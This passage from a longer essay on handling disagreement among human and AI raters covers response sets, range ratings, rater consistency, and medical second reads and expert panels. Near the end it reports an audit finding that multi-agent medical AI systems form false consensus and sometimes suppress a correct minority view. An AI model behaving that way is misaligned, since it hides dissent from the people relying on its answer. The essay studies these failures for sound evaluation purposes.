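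Language models that act as judges also need to be checked by having them rate the same items again, which is easy to do. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that such judges often disagree with their own earlier ratings. Some of that variation comes from the random sampling models use to produce text, so a change in a model's rating is weaker evidence about the item than a change in a person's.

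### Letting raters accept more than one answer

On most labelling forms, a rater who thinks both answers are fine still has to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking instead for the rater's response set, which is every label they consider reasonable. For a choice between answers A and B, the response set can be only A, only B, or both.

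Their model of a forced choice has two stages. First, the rater forms a response set, which error can make different from the one she would settle on after careful thought. She then picks a single label from that set, because the form allows only one. If θ* lists the shares of raters holding each careful response set, the forced-choice shares are O = F(Eθ*), where E holds the probabilities of each error and F holds the probabilities of picking each label from each set.

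This invented example uses two versions of the tenant's deposit case. In one, she never says where she lives, and most raters would accept either answer on reflection. In the other, the facts are clear, but raters disagree about whether the assistant should take her side. Assume that each rater reports their careful response set 90% of the time and each of the two other sets 5% of the time. Raters who would accept either answer pick A 70% of the time when they have to choose, perhaps because A comes with a finished letter.

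| | Ambiguous version | Contested version |
|---|---|---|
| Careful view: only A | 20% | 62% |
| Careful view: only B | 20% | 38% |
| Careful view: either | 60% | 0% |
| After errors: only A | 22% | 57.7% |
| After errors: only B | 22% | 37.3% |
| After errors: either | 56% | 5% |
| Forced choice: A | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Forced choice: B | 38.8% | 38.8% |

For the ambiguous version, the share choosing A is 0.22 + 0.7 × 0.56 = 0.612. For the contested version, it is 0.577 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.612. No number of extra forced choices will separate the two versions, but asking raters whether both answers are acceptable will, because 56% would say yes for the ambiguous version and 5% for the contested one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that whenever there are more possible response sets than labels on the form, infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced choices.

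Guerdan and colleagues developed the model to test language models that replace human raters. A team normally chooses the judge model that most often matches the human labels. But a judge and a person may find the same two labels acceptable and pick different ones, so the match rate partly measures whether they break ties the same way. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, they found that the standard method could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets.

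An earlier version of the study gives some idea of how much tie-breaking varies. Guerdan and colleagues asked each model for both a forced choice and a response set, and estimated how often a model that had picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from about 0.10 to 0.53 depending on the model. The existing human datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about what the human raters would also have accepted. The experiments show how badly forced choices can mislead if people behave in those ways, but they don't measure how often people do.

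Collecting response sets takes one more question, but raters have to consider every label instead of stopping at the first good one. A team can limit this extra work by asking for both formats on a small sample and using it to estimate F. In the same earlier version, estimating F from 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing it exactly. This shortcut relies on all raters breaking ties the same way. If raters who side with tenants nearly always resolve a tie in favour of A, and the others don't, a single F will be wrong for both groups.

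If the question says "Select every answer that could be right", a rater who doesn't know tenancy law may tick both answers, and her response will look the same as that of a lawyer who knows that both are acceptable. Two separate boxes, one for "both are acceptable" and one for "I can't tell which is right", would separate doubt from ambiguity. Guerdan and colleagues similarly recommend a clearly defined "tie" or "maybe" option where possible. Neither approach catches confident mistakes, because the three raters who are sure about the fourteen days will tick only A.

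### Ranges, and what to do about them

Guerdan and colleagues' model covers only discrete labels. On a continuous scale, such as toxicity from none to extreme, a range serves the same purpose as a response set. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked each rater for the lowest and highest scores they would accept for an item. They preferred this to asking raters for their confidence because people are generally bad at estimating their own uncertainty.

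They calculate two scores from the ranges. The ambiguity score is the average width. The disagreement score is based on overlap. For each pair of raters, they take the share of the first rater's range that the second's covers, and subtract the share that a randomly placed range as wide as the second's would be expected to cover. If the whole scale has length 1, that expected share equals the width of the second range. They add up the results over each rater's peers, average the totals over raters and reverse the sign, so a positive score means the ranges overlap less than expected by chance. Invented ranges for two raters illustrate the calculation.

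| | First rater | Second rater | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sure, same view | 0.4–0.5 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| Both unsure, same view | 0.2–0.8 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Both sure, opposite views | 0.1–0.2 | 0.8–0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both unsure, opposite views | 0.0–0.4 | 0.6–1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the last two rows, two people with narrow, firmly opposed ranges get a lower disagreement score than two hesitant people, even though the first pair's views are further apart. When two ranges don't overlap, the score depends on how wide they are, not on the distance between them. A team looking for conflicts of values would benefit from recording that distance too.

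Chen and Zhang use the scores to decide what to do with each item. Items with high ambiguity scores get more context. An item with a high disagreement score goes to a new group, whose members rate it independently, see each other's ranges and discuss them in a live chat. The group's task is to propose a general guideline that would prevent similar disagreements, though it does not have to settle the item itself. The guideline then becomes part of the instructions.

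They tested both remedies with crowdworkers, who rated 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 short comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity. Raters might want context for both tasks, since "bank" can mean a riverside or a business, and a rude reply can look different next to the comment that provoked it. The researchers withheld this context at first and supplied it later. For words, they used an example sentence, and if a word had several senses, they picked one at random.

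| | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity after adding context, most ambiguous 10% of items | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement after adding guidelines, most disputed 10% of items | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Disagreement after adding context to every item | +2.06% | +3.54% |

The first two rows are encouraging but rest on very little data, since the top 10% of 50 items is only five. Part of the improvement may also be regression to the mean, because items picked for their extreme scores tend to score less extremely the next time, even without any intervention. A control group that re-rated the same items with no new context or guidelines would show how much of the drop comes from this effect.

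The small rise in the third row may occur because more information can reveal disagreements that cautious ratings had hidden. A rater who doesn't know what a comment was replying to may give a wide range. Once she sees the earlier comment, she gives a narrower one, and so does the next rater, who has a different view of what counts as toxic. In the tenant's case, naming the city would settle the deadline, but raters could still disagree about how hard to press the landlord.

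Chen and Zhang also simulated giving each uncertain item only the remedy its scores indicated. Average ambiguity and average disagreement both fell among the treated items, whereas using a single remedy for everything lowered one and raised the other. When they included the items that needed no treatment, the reduction was no longer statistically significant. The case for targeting therefore rests partly on the work it saves. Live discussion requires several people online at once, and in this study a staff member had to watch a dashboard and match them up. Somebody also has to find the context to give raters, which Chen and Zhang already had.

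A wide range, like a tick in both boxes, can come from an uninformed rater or from a well-informed rater judging an ambiguous item. Checking what narrows the range can help to distinguish these cases. If the ranges narrow once raters see the missing fact, the item lacked information. If they stay wide for most people but are narrow for a specialist, the item was probably hard.

### Written reasons

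Asking raters to explain their choices is slower than the other approaches here, but it is the only one that can reveal all four causes of a split, which votes alone don't show. One rater writes that she picked B because she thought it was the answer with the letter, which is a slip. Another writes that fourteen days is the legal deadline, which someone can look up. A third says she assumed the tenant lived in Berlin. A fourth says the landlord deserves a chance to explain.

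Raters' reasons become more useful when other people judge them. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this on a task in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the first round, raters labeled 500 items from an existing dataset and wrote an explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. In the second, raters judged whether each explanation was a valid reason for its label, making four judgments per explanation and 7,732 in total. A label counts as an error if it has no valid reason, and otherwise as legitimate variation, even if another label on the same item also has a valid reason.

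According to Chew and colleagues, the second round took place two months after the first and did not show raters who had written each reason, so the review works as a kind of repeat rating. If a rater rejects her own reason without recognising it, she has withdrawn her label on a second look, which is what defines a slip. Unlike an ordinary repeat, the review can also show why she changed her mind.

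Chew and colleagues fitted their own model to these data and found all three kinds of error (item effects, stable habits and momentary lapses), along with a fourth component for how well a particular rater suits a particular item. These errors all appeared in a short exercise in everyday logic, so it would be risky to look for a single cause of disagreement in a messier dataset.

Peer reviewers can miss errors they share. If three of five raters believe in the fourteen-day deadline, they will accept "fourteen days is the law" as a valid reason, and the error will pass as legitimate variation. Raters also give their reasons after deciding, so one who chose on instinct may write down whatever sounds respectable. But unlike a bare vote, a written reason gives an expert something specific to check.

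This takes a lot of annotation work. The study needed almost four explanations and more than fifteen further judgments per item. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether software could find the errors instead. GPT-4 did best but did worse than people, though this 2024 result is weak evidence about current models. Many teams will be able to pay for written reasons only on items where raters split. That is sensible as long as they remember that the most widely shared mistakes produce no splits and so are never reviewed.

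*ToxiREX* replaces free text with a fixed set of questions. Annotators read each Reddit comment in its thread and, if they thought it might be toxic, answered further questions about what it implied. They recorded whom the comment was about, whether it attributed a situation, a quality or a behaviour to that person or group, and whether the writer believed this, wanted it or intended to bring it about. A threat, for example, is an intention to put a person or group in a bad situation in the future.

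Two annotators who disagree about whether a comment is toxic can then find the question they answered differently. Sometimes it is a question of fact. In this scheme, a claim that some group is naturally superior counts as toxic only if an expert would disbelieve it. One annotator may think experts reject the claim while another thinks they accept it, even if the two agree about values.

Fixed questions make reasons easy to compare by computer across the dataset's six languages, but they capture only the reasons that the designers foresaw. An annotator who sees nothing toxic in a comment skips most of the remaining questions, so there is often no second set of answers to compare. The *ToxiREX* team still needed annotators to revisit their disagreements and separate errors from defensible readings. A new project could begin by collecting free-text explanations for a few hundred disagreements,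 then turn the most common reasons into tick boxes.

### Rewording and reordering the item

Everything so far assumes that the rater has an opinion to report. Survey researchers have long doubted this. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave close to random answers. They had no settled view but answered anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later showed that people often assemble a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

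Ghafouri and colleagues apply this work to chatbot ratings and distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude reflects no preference. A constructed preference is real when the rater answers but depends on the wording or the occasion. A measurement artefact comes from a faulty form or a rater who misread it. A genuine preference stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as asking on another day, rewording the question or swapping the order of the answers.

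Swapping is particularly easy with preference labels. If a rater chooses A when A comes first and B when B comes first, she is choosing by position rather than content. A team that already collects repeat ratings can swap the order in half of them without collecting more ratings. The other half should keep the original order so the team can tell whether a changed choice came from the new order or from the passage of time.

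In PRISM, a collection of scored chatbot conversations, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case they classified as a constructed preference, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind.

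These shares cover only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall. The classification is also partly circular, because Ghafouri and colleagues use the content of an exchange to separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences. Their finding that all inconsistent scores for greetings were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definition.

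To test the effect of wording, they used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, one score in six differed from its counterpart by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to maximise its power by manipulating the boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. The second request is equally dangerous but sounds more like an engineering problem, and the rater may have responded to its apparent purpose, which some people would consider relevant to harm. Any such test depends on someone deciding in advance that two wordings mean the same thing.

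Some inconsistent answers are still informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn from. That person would match their own earlier answer only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), not far above the 50% expected from random answers. A strict cut-off for self-agreement would exclude that person along with people who have no preference.

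### Removing noise or removing people

Ghafouri and colleagues show that using these tests to drop unreliable raters can change the labels considerably. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, filtering out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter does not appear to target any demographic group.

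If the inconsistent raters shared everyone else's opinions but made errors in both directions when reporting them, removing them would make the results clearer without moving the average much. A 13-point shift in one direction needs another explanation. Careless raters may drift towards the low end of the scale, in which case the filter is right to remove them. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

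The scale itself may partly explain why lenient raters look less consistent than strict ones. A rater who scores every dangerous prompt between 90 and 100 can never give two of them scores 15 points apart, while one who thinks most of them deserve about 60 has room to vary in both directions. The second rater will tend to look inconsistent even if she is just as careful. PluriHarms also had no one rate the same prompt twice. It had to compare scores for similar prompts, so a rater who draws fine distinctions between them can look unreliable too.

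The filter may therefore remove some noise, but it also removes a more permissive view of harm, and the data don't show how much of each. A model trained on the filtered labels would probably refuse more requests, but Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it's unknown whether the model would be better. Their evidence from PRISM suggests that a more cautious first step would be to drop items on which people may have no real opinion, such as greetings, and keep the raters.

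Before removing raters, a team can ask them to score the same prompts again a few weeks later. A rater who changes her score for a prompt from 40 to 90 was probably guessing, at least about that prompt. If she gives it 40 again, she may still be mistaken, but deleting her labels would mean deciding whose judgment counts.

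## Second reads and expert panels

A test of whether a model gives correct legal advice needs a reference label for each item, meaning one answer that counts as true. Medicine has the same need, and it has several standard procedures for reaching a single answer when opinions conflict.

### From a second read to a panel

In independent double reading, a second qualified reader judges the item without seeing the first reader's answer, because a reader who only checks a colleague's answer may approve it without enough scrutiny. Double reading finds disagreements but doesn't resolve them.

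In arbitration, a third and generally more senior reader decides the cases on which the first two disagree. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, used arbitration to build a test for AI systems that answer questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two oncologists from a group of four separately answered each of 500 questions, and could abstain if the records didn't support an answer. They agreed on 326. For each of the others, a senior haematologist compared the two answers, chose one or wrote another, and recorded the reason for the disagreement. This settled 143 more questions.

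| What the haematologist found | Questions |
|---|---|
| Equivalent answers in different words | 56 |
| A mistake or omission that would not change treatment | 52 |
| Different conclusions that would change treatment | 12 |
| Ambiguous question or evidence | 10 |
| One oncologist had abstained | 8 |
| Both answers right, at different levels of detail | 5 |

In 61 of the 143 cases, the oncologists did not really disagree about the patient, and a stricter answer form might have prevented the split.

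An arbitrated label can still be wrong, or be one of several good answers. The haematologist who made the rulings had also drafted the questions, and no second reviewer checked the rulings. The ten ambiguous questions stayed in the test, each with a single reference answer. The AI system's answers later differed from the reference on 115 questions. The haematologist attributed 11 of these differences to annotation errors and classed another 39 as acceptable or ambiguous.

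Majority vote needs at least three readers, who don't have to discuss the case. Their votes count equally regardless of rank, but the most knowledgeable readers can be outvoted, as the two former housing advisers were in the tenant's case. In live consensus, the readers first judge alone, then meet to discuss every disagreement until they all agree.

Anonymous discussion in rounds goes back to the Delphi method of the 1960s, which Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) summarise in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. Experts give an estimate by questionnaire, justify it and reconsider it over several rounds. A facilitator passes summaries between them so that they never deal with one another directly. The process stops after a fixed number of rounds or once everyone agrees. Newer online versions often drop the facilitator and let members read each other's comments under pseudonyms.

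### What a majority vote misses

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared majority vote with live consensus. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) on a five-step scale. They first graded alone, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

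The final grade differed from the majority's on 113 photographs, and in 97 of those the discussion made the grade more severe. The panel's final grade was moderate or worse for 210 photographs. The majority vote had missed 25 of them, or 11.9%, and in 22 of the 25 the majority grade was no disease. Individual specialists had missed between 18% and 26%.

Many disagreements about these photographs concern very small details. Three less specialised ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority differed from the panel on 193. A retina specialist reviewed these and judged that the ophthalmologists had missed tiny bulges in the blood vessels in 69 cases. In 39 cases the question was whether a mark was real or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. A reader who spots a bulge can show it to the others in a discussion, but in a vote two colleagues who missed it can outvote her.

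The discussions also led the specialists to make the grading rules more precise, because they found the official definitions unclear at the boundaries between grades. For swelling at the centre of the retina, some had been counting deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, although the protocol said one. The panel settled on one disc diameter for this set of photographs, but the standard was two for a separate set that the team used to tune its AI model. The same photograph could therefore be positive in one set and negative in the other, with three specialists agreeing on each label.

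Krause and colleagues compared the majority vote with a consensus of the same three people, so the 11.9% measures how much their discussion changed. Measuring how often the discussion was right would require an outside test, such as a more detailed retinal scan.

Panels are expensive, but a team can reserve them for a small share of its data. Krause and colleagues adjudicated 3,737 photographs for tuning, equal to 0.22% of the training set, and left the other 1.6 million with ordinary grades. Better reference labels also made progress easier to see. The team scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. For mild or worse disease, sharper images seemed to add only about 1% when the majority vote was the reference, but AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when the panel's consensus was used instead.

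### Breast biopsies

In breast pathology, the reference diagnosis also comes from a panel. In *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, three experienced pathologists read 240 biopsies independently, then held several meetings and webinars to agree on each diagnosis. Pathologists from eight US states read sets of 60 biopsies.

A single reading agreed with the reference 75.3% of the time on average, but agreement varied widely by diagnosis. *Progress in Medicine* (2015) reports that in a study by the medical researcher Joann Elmore and her colleagues, agreement was 96% for invasive cancer and 48% for atypia (abnormal but non-cancerous cells). The atypia figure fits with Jackson and colleagues' finding that pathologists repeated their own atypia diagnosis only 53% of the time, since a pathologist whose own answer changes between readings can't reliably match a panel's.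 Three other experts might also have given those slides a different reference diagnosis.

In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions*, Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) simulated different rules for when to get a second read of a biopsy. According to Cutler and Kolter's summary, second reads of every biopsy cut misclassification from 24.7% to about 18%, and they helped regardless of how confident the pathologist was. A labelling team that asks for second reads only when a rater feels unsure will therefore miss many errors that a second read could catch.

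### Two panels, the same X-rays

None of this shows whether a different panel would reach the same conclusions. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) tested that in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*. They collected 1,100 chest X-rays from five hospitals in India, choosing 500 of them because the original report mentioned something abnormal. Nine American board-certified radiologists formed two separate groups, and three from each group independently looked for six findings in each X-ray.

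Each trio then held up to two rounds of online discussion about the X-rays its members disagreed on. The members took turns in random order, labelling the X-ray again and leaving comments without knowing who the others were. The two trios never saw each other's labels. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreements.

The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works when the set of raters changes. The last three columns compare one trio's answer with the other's.

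| Finding | Two single readers | Majority vote | Present if any reader says so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Airspace opacity (a hazy patch) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax (air outside the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
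| Nodules (small round spots) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Discussion resolved 88% of the disagreements inside the panels within two rounds, but it did not consistently bring the two panels closer to each other. They agreed more after discussion on fractures and edema, about the same on an enlarged heart, airspace opacity and pneumothorax, and less on nodules.

The drop for nodules comes partly from how Duggan and colleagues counted hedges. Readers could "hedge" on a nodule instead of calling it present or absent, and the second panel did so more often where the first had said "absent". They counted every hedge as "present", so in those cases the second panel's doubt was recorded as disagreement with the first.

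Duggan and colleagues sort the disagreements into three types, which map fairly well onto hard and ambiguous items.

Detection means a reader overlooked something. This was the only source of disagreement about fractures, and readers who had missed one usually accepted it as soon as a colleague pointed it out. These items are hard, although some misses must be slips that the reader would have caught alone on another day. Chatbot raters face a similar problem when a legal answer cites an invented court case.

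In thresholding disagreements, everyone sees the faint mark but they disagree about whether it is enough to count. Edema and an enlarged heart mostly caused this kind of disagreement. The items are ambiguous because the instructions don't set a cut-off, and Duggan and colleagues recommend agreeing on clear ones.

Classification disputes arise when readers agree that something is there but not on what it is. For example, infection and fluid can look the same on an X-ray. As with the tiny photographs, whether such an item is hard or ambiguous depends on whether anyone can get better evidence, here a CT scan. In 15 of the first panel's 51 disputes over whether an X-ray showed an opacity or edema, the panel concluded that both were present, so neither side was wrong.

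For detection problems, accepting any reader's positive report takes less work than discussion. Counting a fracture as present if any of the three readers reported one gave an alpha of 0.75, slightly above the 0.74 after two rounds of comments. The rule works when readers often miss things but rarely report things that aren't there. For airspace opacity it did much worse than a majority vote, because the reader quickest to report it decided the label. A labelling team could use the rule for concrete faults, such as a bug in a program, as long as somebody checks the reported bug.

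### What it means when panels agree

When labellers split on an item, any labelling team can test it by having two panels discuss it separately. If both panels reach the same answer, something in the item probably led them there, which suggests the item is hard. If they reach opposite answers, at least one panel agreed without finding an answer that others would also find. Duggan and colleagues show an X-ray on which this happened. Some radiologists saw a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung and others didn't, and after discussion one panel settled on "present" and the other on "absent". A team that had hired only one of the panels would have had no reason to doubt its label.

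For a single item, opposite answers from two panels are more informative than matching ones, because panels can easily match by luck. Suppose 70% of raters would choose A on an item that has no right answer. A majority of three picks A about 78% of the time, so two panels that vote without discussion will match on 66% of such items. It therefore helps to compare the panels before and after they talk. On airspace opacity, discussion increased agreement within panels but did not make their answers more reproducible (alpha was 0.62 before discussion and 0.61 after).

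The test is more informative across a batch of items. Suppose both panels decide the same 100 split items and disagree on 20. If the outcome is effectively a coin toss whenever an item has no findable answer, the panels will agree on half of those items by chance, so 20 disagreements imply about 40 arbitrary labels. If discussion of those items ends in "yes" 80% of the time, the panels will disagree on only 32% of them (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so 20 disagreements imply about 62 arbitrary labels.

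Panels can also give opposite answers because they apply different standards. In Duggan and colleagues' study, the second panel marked between 25 and 66 more X-rays positive than the first for every finding except fractures. When nearly all the disagreements go in one direction, the panels are probably using different thresholds, and a clearer instruction may fix the problem. Disagreements in both directions look more like chance. However, two panels with different values would also disagree consistently, and clarifying the instruction would not help.

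Matching answers show only that the result is reproducible. Two panels that both believe in the fourteen-day deadline will agree every time, even if the deadline is wrong.

### Which disagreements discussion resolves

Schaekermann and colleagues ran the most detailed study of this, with 316 online crowdworkers in the main condition. One task was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic. The other, which had written rules, was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. The workers labelled items alone and then joined groups of three, each with one dissenter, for two rounds of typed discussion. Each worker then privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". The analysis covers 308 groups, about a third of which had shrunk to two people with opposing views.

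After the discussion, the workers marked why they thought people disagreed about the item. Other things equal, the odds of agreeing on a label were about a ninth as high in groups where everyone called the case subjective as in groups where nobody called it that. For "fuzzy definition" and "contradictory evidence", the odds were about a quarter as high. This fits the idea that discussion settles hard items better than ambiguous or contested ones. But the workers gave their reasons afterwards, and someone who has just failed to convince anyone in two rounds may well conclude that the question is subjective.

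Workers can agree on a wrong label, but Schaekermann and colleagues had known answers for 25 of the sentences and could check accuracy. Workers who discussed the sentences became more accurate, unlike those who only reconsidered their labels or who learned that others disagreed but couldn't talk to them. The two groups without discussion had only 24 and 26 people, but the difference suggests that the arguments helped more than the second look.

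Groups that said an item needed expertise were much less likely to be right when they agreed. The estimate is imprecise, but the finding is plausible, since three people who don't know tenancy law can talk each other into an answer when they need a tenancy lawyer. Agreement was more often correct when members named missing context as the problem. The task rules barred workers from assuming anything beyond the sentence, so noticing a gap may have reminded them to stop guessing.

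More surprisingly, groups whose members wrote similar amounts agreed less often and were right less often. Perhaps in the successful groups one person had the decisive point and the others had little to add.

### Choosing items for a second read

A team that can't get a second read for every item can try to predict where readers will disagree. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained models to do this for retinal photographs. Most photographs had between one and three grades, and more than 20% had grades on both sides of the threshold for referring a patient to a specialist.

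They measured disagreement as the probability that two grades drawn at random from those an image received would differ:

U = 1 − Σ pₗ²

Here pₗ is the share of doctors who gave grade l. U is 0 if every doctor gives the same grade and 0.5 if they divide evenly between two grades.

One way to predict U is to train a model to predict the grades and measure how uncertain its predictions are. The other is to train a model to predict U directly. The direct method did better, with an AUC of 78.1% for picking out images with high disagreement, against 76.6% for the best version of the indirect method. When the target was the variance of the grades, which gives more weight to large disagreements, the figures were 74.8% and 70.6%.

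Raghu and colleagues prove that the indirect method is biased if the doctors have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history. Suppose, for example, that raters can see which city a tenant lives in but the model can't, and that answer A is right in half the cities and B in the other half. The raters always agree, but a model that predicts labels can only assign 50% to each answer, so it gives a U of 0.5 and sends every item for a second read. A model trained on the disagreements themselves predicts a U of 0.

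An AUC of 78% is good enough to put the items annotators are most likely to disagree on first in the queue for second reads, but not to skip second reads for the rest. The model also learns only from visible disagreement, so it won't flag an error that every annotator makes.

A split doesn't always call for a second person, either. Raghu and colleagues cite a study of tuberculosis diagnosis in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time. If these were yes-or-no judgments, subtracting the second rate from the first, as in the section on repeat ratings, leaves only 5 percentage points for lasting differences between radiologists, so most of the disagreement would also have shown up if one radiologist had read the same scans twice.

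Two photographs from the same project are a good argument for keeping the original votes. All the doctors gave one photograph the lowest grade, "no retinopathy", while the other received a wide range of grades. A panel later discussed both and gave each the lowest grade, so a dataset with only the panel's grades would show no difference between them.

### How panels go wrong

**Deference.** People may defer to a senior colleague who is wrong, or to whoever sounds most certain. Requiring unanimity can add false confidence. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research finding that jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their minds more and reported more confidence in the result. Duggan and colleagues guarded against deference by hiding the readers' identities and randomizing the speaking order. In arbitration, the senior reader can record an answer before seeing the other two readers'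 answers, and a second arbiter can redo a sample without knowing the first one's rulings.

**Growing majorities.** Discussion can make a vote less accurate. In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) gave groups of 20 people questions with two possible answers, such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think science improves our lives. Participants answered, saw how the others had voted and answered again. In the 33 groups where most people were right at first, accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points on average. In the 26 where most were wrong, it fell by 6.3 points. In one group, support for a wrong answer rose from 53% to 74%.

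People in the majority have little reason to switch, so most switches are towards the majority answer. People who were wrong changed their answers more often than those who were right (21% against 13%), but not often enough to correct groups that started with a wrong majority. Becker and colleagues recommend keeping votes independent where a group must vote. If people have to talk, they should share facts but not their verdicts.

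Arguments help more than vote counts, but bad arguments persuade people too. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) showed crowdworkers a written argument for the opposite answer and let them reconsider. In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. The final version admitted only workers who wrote complex explanations, as judged by a readability formula, and their individual accuracy rose from 58% to 78%. That filter would also exclude a knowledgeable person who writes in short, plain sentences. It would be better to require evidence that others can check. In Duggan and colleagues' study, one radiologist overturned a majority by measuring the heart's width against the chest's.

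**Shared error.** More readers don't help if they all make the same mistake. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* tested second opinions on skin biopsies, where a single reading differed from the reference panel 47.9% of the time. With second opinions on every biopsy, the rate was still 44.8%. Overly severe diagnoses fell from 6.3% to 3.1%, but overly mild ones barely changed, from 41.6% to 41.7%. Either most pathologists underrate the same lesions, or the reference panel uses lower thresholds for severe diagnoses than the profession does. Second opinions alone can't show which explanation is right.

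Sending only split items to an expert misses the errors that both raters make, even if the expert is always right. Suppose 70% of raters wrongly believe in the fourteen-day deadline, and a tenancy lawyer decides every split between two raters. Both raters will be wrong on 49% of the items that depend on the deadline, and the lawyer will never see those items because the raters agree. The safeguard is to send her a random sample of the unanimous items too. If she checks 100 and finds no errors, the true error rate among unanimous items is probably below 3%.

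**AI agents on a panel.** Some developers replace the panel with several AI agents that play different specialists, discuss a case and agree on an answer. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six such systems on 14,400 medical cases, using another AI system to look for failures in the discussions. In 98% of cases, agents repeated their initial views at least once instead of going back to the evidence. In 29%, the final answer relied on an agent's assigned role instead of the evidence. In 5%, the system suppressed a correct minority view.

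These rates are approximate because medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 flagged failures they checked. Still, the panels were not reliably worth their extra cost. They improved on a single model in some settings, but many scored lower than the single model when it was already strong.

Agents that run on the same model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement may be little more reliable than one agent's opinion. A team that uses them can at least combine different models, have each agent answer before it sees the others' answers, remove the agents' job titles before the final decision, and keep any dissenting answer for a human to read.

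### A protocol for labelling teams

A team can adapt the clinical procedures for test items and for the small set of items it uses to choose between models, but using them on a whole training set would be too expensive.

1. Two raters label each item independently. They can abstain, and they write a sentence of explanation. The team keeps these first labels permanently.
2. When they split, each rater looks at the item again alone, without learning what the other one said. This removes many slips. Someone also checks whether the two answers mean the same thing.
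3. The remaining splits go to three new raters. If the explanations suggest that the item needs special knowledge, at least one of them should have it. Each gives a label and points to evidence before seeing anything from the others.
4. The three discuss the item in writing, under pseudonyms, for up to two rounds. They argue about evidence and instructions, and nobody sees a running tally. In Duggan and colleagues' study, the first round brought the largest change for every finding.
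5. Each member votes privately for A, B, "both acceptable" or "cannot be settled". Pay doesn't depend on whether they agree.
6. A second panel repeats the process on a random sample of the splits, starting from the original item. A specialist also checks a random sample of the items on which the first two raters agreed.

Suppose two raters label each of 1,000 items, they disagree on 200, and a second look resolves half of those. The first labels take 2,000 judgments and the second looks take 400. A panel of three with two rounds of discussion needs up to nine judgments per item, so the remaining 100 items need up to 900 more. Sending 50 of them to a second panel adds at most 450.

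A panel should be able to record "cannot be settled" as a normal result, with a reason. If a fact is missing, someone can add it and have the item reviewed again. If the instructions are vague, the team can write a rule, as long as it also relabels earlier items that the rule affects. An item that needs an expert can wait for one. If the panel members understand each other and still want different things from the assistant, the team should keep the distribution of votes instead of choosing a single label.

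A score that assumes one right answer should exclude unsettled items, but the team should publish how many it excluded. Moll and colleagues report leaving out 31 of their 500 questions because both oncologists, or the haematologist, had abstained. Deleting such items without reporting them makes a test look more clear-cut than the work it represents. Counting them as "yes" or "no" creates the kind of artificial disagreement that Duggan and colleagues got with nodules.

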